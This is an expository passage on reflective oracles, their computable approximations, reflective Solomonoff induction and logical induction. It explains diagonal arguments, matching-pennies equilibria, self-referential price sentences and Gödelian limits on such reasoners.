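Wyeth and colleagues describe a diagonal strategy that on day t queries an oracle about what the t-th machine is likely to do, then does the opposite. Ordinarily this would show that the strategy is missing from the list of machines. But a machine with access to the oracle can carry it out, so it must be on the list, say as number s. On day s it queries the oracle about itself, and the oracle answers at random.

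Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles for games in which each player tries to predict the others. The players can ask the oracle about each other's probabilities instead of simulating each other endlessly. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so any predictable player loses. Players who care mainly about the current round learn to choose heads and tails about equally often, although they are not designed to randomize.

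### What a computable oracle keeps

No program can be a reflective oracle, but Wyeth and colleagues show how a program can approach one through a sequence of finite tables. The k-th table covers only the first k questions, uses answer probabilities that are multiples of 1/2^k, and is based on running machines for at most k steps. A program can check whether such a table is consistent so far. If it is, the program looks for a larger table that changes the old entries only slightly. If there is none, the program goes back and tries a different table. Every entry eventually converges.

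The grid causes no trouble. Every grid includes 1/2, and for a liar machine that needs 2/3, the nearest multiple of 1/1024 is off by about 0.0003, an error the method allows. The main problem is running time. There are about 10^30 ways to fill in a table of ten entries from a grid of 1,025 values, and the program can never rule out having to go back and change an entry. The limit exists, but no one can tell from the current table how close the table is to it.

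Exactness is a more delicate idealization, because the oracle tosses a coin only if a probability exactly equals the threshold. Wyeth and colleagues discuss a result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, who add a tiny random amount to each player's rewards. In matching pennies, heads and tails then almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players don't randomize and cannot learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players' beliefs cover only a countable class of games, which excludes such arbitrary real-valued changes. That saves the theorem, but a real machine can hardly rely on exact ties. A more robust design would change the odds gradually within a narrow band around the threshold. The rule would then be continuous, so Brouwer's theorem would apply, and the liar machine's probability would end up within the band.

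In recent work, Meulemans and colleagues relax other parts of the idealization by defining an oracle that answers questions about only one predictor's forecasts. Before each output, a machine has to fix how many questions it will ask. This oracle doesn't have to supply probabilities for machines that never stop, but agents that use it can plan only approximately and for a limited number of steps.

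*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that with an unrestricted reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to the class it predicts. By contrast, the best predictor for all computable processes is not itself computable. An ordinary oracle does not solve this problem, because the best predictor for everything computable with that oracle needs a stronger oracle, and so on without end.

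Such a predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of what it sees. Suppose that every second digit of a sequence repeats the one before, while an adversary chooses the others after looking at the predictor's forecasts. By an earlier result, a standard predictor without the oracle can fail to learn even this pattern. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns it, and bounds its total error. If describing the rule takes K bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss by more than ε is at most (K + C) × 0.35/ε², where C is a constant. If K + C were 1,000, we would expect at most about 35,000 forecasts in the whole infinite sequence to miss by more than 0.1.

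All these results assume that everyone consults the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) raises a related worry about agents with unlimited computing power inside the world they predict. No such agent exists, so one would like to treat it as a limit of agents with increasing computing power, but that limit may depend on how fast the agent's power grows compared with that of its surroundings, much as the probability in Jaynes's array depends on the ratio of columns to rows.

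### A market in self-referring sentences

The third construction is computable from the start. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 80 cents corresponds to a probability of 80 per cent. Prices change daily while a separate program proves more theorems. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably fast can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

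Suppose each day's market includes the sentence "Today's price of this sentence is below 80 cents". If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is true, and a trader who buys a share gains 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and a trader who sells a share keeps 90 cents. Either mispricing would make some trader rich if it happened often enough. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that the price therefore tends to 80 cents, and that the same holds for any other threshold strictly between $0 and $1.

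On any given day the sentence is still either true or false, depending on whether the price is very slightly below 80 cents. But if the share of days on which it is true converges, the limit is 80 per cent. The price is then a sensible estimate, although anyone who could see enough decimal places would know whether the sentence was true.

Here too, the definition requires continuity, so each trader's purchases and sales must vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise a trader could buy at every price below 80 cents and sell at every price of 80 cents or more, and no price would satisfy everyone. When trades vary continuously, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist each day, and a program can find fractions close enough to them by searching.

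Gödel's theorems still limit logical inductors. If a sentence is neither provable nor disprovable, the probability a logical inductor assigns it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic (PA) therefore never becomes fully confident of Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. But for any computable function f, the probability it assigns on day n to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows.

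The remaining idealization is unlimited time. Each day's calculation is finite, but known methods are far too slow to use, and the guarantees concern only the long run. *Logical Induction* gives the example of a logical inductor whose prices someone sets to zero on day 23. It still meets the definition, because no trader can earn an unlimited amount from one bad day. So the theorem about the 80-cent sentence doesn't guarantee how close the price will be on any particular day.
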